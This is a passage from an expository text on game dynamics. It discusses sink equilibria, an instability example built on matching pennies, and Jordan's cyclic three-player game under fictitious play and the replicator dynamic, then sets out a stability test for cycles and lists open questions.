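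With three players, a sink equilibrium can be unstable even though none of its pure profiles is a local source. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos built an example around matching pennies in 2026. A third player chooses to be in or out. While that player is in, Row and Column play matching pennies, with Row as the matcher. While that player is out, Row still prefers to match, but Column always prefers tails. The third player earns the following:

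| | HH | HT | TT | TH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Out | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only profile outside the sink equilibrium is TH with the third player out. All three players would leave it, and nobody at a neighbouring profile wants to move there. If Row and Column each start by showing heads half the time and the third player is almost certainly in, out earns the third player 2.5 on average and in earns 0.5, so the third player starts to leave. Row and Column have no reason to move from one half at first, because matching pennies doesn't push them away from the centre. All eight profiles soon have substantial probability, including the one outside the sink equilibrium.

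The escape starts from states in which all strategies are in use, and it happens under every follow-the-regularised-leader rule, including the replicator dynamic. The centre of the matching pennies game is a mixed local source, so the example is consistent with the earlier theory.

Abbadi and colleagues restore stability with a condition on joint gains. A set of profiles is resilient to aggregate deviations if the joint gain from any profile inside it to any profile outside is never positive. If all these gains are negative, the set's content is an attractor under the replicator dynamic and all the family's other rules that never let a probability reach zero. If some are zero, the content is still an attractor of the replicator dynamic, provided the set is closed under moves that don't lower the mover's payoff.

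In the three-player example, the joint gain from moving from (HH, in) to (TH, out) is 10 − 1 = 9. If the payoff of 10 were 1 instead, no arrow would change, but this joint gain would be zero and all the others would be zero or negative, so the set would be an attractor of the replicator dynamic. The arrows alone therefore don't determine whether the set is stable.

Resilience is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Abbadi and colleagues prove, for the whole family of rules including the projection dynamic, that a subgame is stable if every move out of it lowers the mover's payoff, whatever the joint gains. They also prove that the pure profiles in any stable set must be closed under profitable moves. The arrows therefore always limit which sets can be stable, and they determine whether a subgame is stable.

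This is enough for many large games. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, some path of improving moves leads to a pure equilibrium. If such a game has no ties, its attractors are exactly the strict pure equilibria. Abbadi and colleagues cite a result by Johnston and co-authors about random games with at least one pure equilibrium and few strategies per player. As the number of players grows, the share of these games that are weakly acyclic approaches one exponentially fast.

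Correctly identifying the attractor is not always enough to predict where the paths end up. Abbadi and colleagues plot four games that have the same preference graph and differ in one payoff. In all four, the only attractor is the whole strategy space, but the paths end up on different faces of it.

### Jordan's game

A cycle of more than four arrows gives a much more precise prediction than matching pennies does. In Jordan's game, three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 tries to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1, each getting 1 for differing and −1 for matching.

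At HHH and TTT everyone loses and wants to switch, so these two profiles are sources. In each of the other six, exactly one player loses. At HHT, for example, player 1 matches player 2 and switches to tails. At THT, player 3 then matches player 1 and switches to heads. Continuing in this way gives the cycle

HHT → THT → THH → TTH → HTH → HTT → HHT.

No arrow leads out of the six profiles, so they form the only sink equilibrium. If the eight profiles are drawn as the corners of a cube, its content is six of the cube's twelve edges.

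Suppose the players follow fictitious play in continuous time. Each player's lead is the size of the gap between the total payoffs that heads and tails would have earned so far. At every profile on the cycle, the losing player's lead shrinks at rate 2, and the other two players' leads grow at rate 2. Just after a switch, let m be the lead of the player who is now losing and n the lead of the third player. The player who has just switched has a lead of zero. When the losing player's lead reaches zero, the other two leads have each grown by m, to m and m + n. The player with m + n is the next to lose. Each stay at a profile therefore turns the pair (m, n) into (m + n, m).

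If the leads start at 1 and 1, the lengths of the stays are proportional to the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. The ratio between one stay and the next approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618, so each lap of six stays takes about 18 times as long as the previous lap. When a stay ends, it makes up 38% of the record. Each player's share of heads keeps swinging between about 19% and 81% and never settles at the equilibrium, where all three players show heads half the time.

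The replicator dynamic also moves away from the equilibrium. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are small displacements of the three probabilities from one half, then u₁′ = −u₂, u₂′ = −u₃ and u₃′ = −u₁. A displacement with u₁ = u₂ = u₃ dies out, but every other displacement contains a rotation that grows like e^(t/2).

| | Matching pennies | Jordan's game |
|---|---|---|
| Sink equilibrium | all four profiles | six of the eight profiles |
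| Leads after a lap of continuous fictitious play | the same | about 18 times as large |
| Time averages | converge to the equilibrium | keep swinging |
| Replicator dynamic near the equilibrium | closed loops | spirals outwards |
| Attractor of the replicator dynamic | the whole square | the six edges of the cycle |

The players as a group do better on the cycle than at the equilibrium. At every profile on the cycle, two players win and one loses, for a total payoff of 1, while the expected total at the equilibrium is zero. Biggar and Shames cite a 2011 result by Kleinberg and co-authors that, in a game with this structure, the total payoff on the cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at the equilibrium.

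### A test for stable cycles

The calculation for Jordan's game works for any repeating sequence of profiles, and in February 2026 Biggar and Papadimitriou turned it into a general test. While players stay at a profile, each strategy's total payoff grows at a constant rate, so the time until the next switch is proportional to the lead that the current strategy must lose. The totals at the end of a stay are therefore a linear function of the totals at its start, and multiplying the matrices for all the stays gives a single matrix for the whole sequence.

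The sequence is stable if this matrix has one eigenvalue larger in absolute value than all others, that eigenvalue is real, and its eigenvector gives each stay a positive length and the right profile. The eigenvalue is then greater than 1, and each lap is longer than the one before by that factor. A computer can do the calculation in time polynomial in the length of the sequence.

They call a cycle persistent if a whole region of starting points follows it forever, and stable if, in addition, all those starting points approach the same pattern of relative leads. The four-cycle of matching pennies is persistent but not stable, because each lap returns every lead to its old value. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 1, and each starting point stays on its own loop.

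A four-cycle inside a larger game is persistent exactly when the mixed equilibrium of its 2×2 subgame is also an equilibrium of the larger game. The best-response loop in the Inner Diamond fails this condition, so fictitious play leaves the loop.

Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a sequence is stable under continuous fictitious play if and only if it is stable under the replicator dynamic. In a stable cycle the leads grow on every lap. Under the replicator dynamic, a player with a large lead is almost certain to play one strategy, just as in fictitious play, so the difference between the two processes over a lap shrinks towards zero as the leads grow. In Jordan's game, the time that replicator paths near the cycle spend at each corner therefore also grows by a factor that approaches the golden ratio.

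Their last theorem uses only the arrows, not the payoffs. If a sink equilibrium consists of a single cycle, with no other arrows among its profiles, then its content is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, for any number of players. If the cycle has four profiles, the attractor is the whole 2×2 square, and if it is longer, the attractor is only the cycle's edges. The theorem covers both Shapley's game and Jordan's game, which earlier proofs treated separately, with any payoffs that produce the same arrows.

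### Open questions

Biggar and Papadimitriou ask whether every unstable sink equilibrium contains a local source. A three-player example by Abbadi and colleagues shows that such an equilibrium need not have a local source among its pure profiles, but leaves the question open. Nobody has a fast method to decide whether the content of a given sink equilibrium is an attractor, or to find the missing points when it is not. Pseudoconvexity and resilience are only sufficient conditions. Abbadi and colleagues ask whether any condition on the payoffs of pure profiles could be both necessary and sufficient.

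Biggar and Papadimitriou consider it plausible, but have not proved, that every asymptotically stable limit set lies on the boundary of the strategy space, where at least one strategy goes unused. They also conjecture that in two-player games the players always take turns switching strategies along a stable cycle. Their test checks a given cycle, and they do not know whether a computer can quickly find a stable one in a large game.
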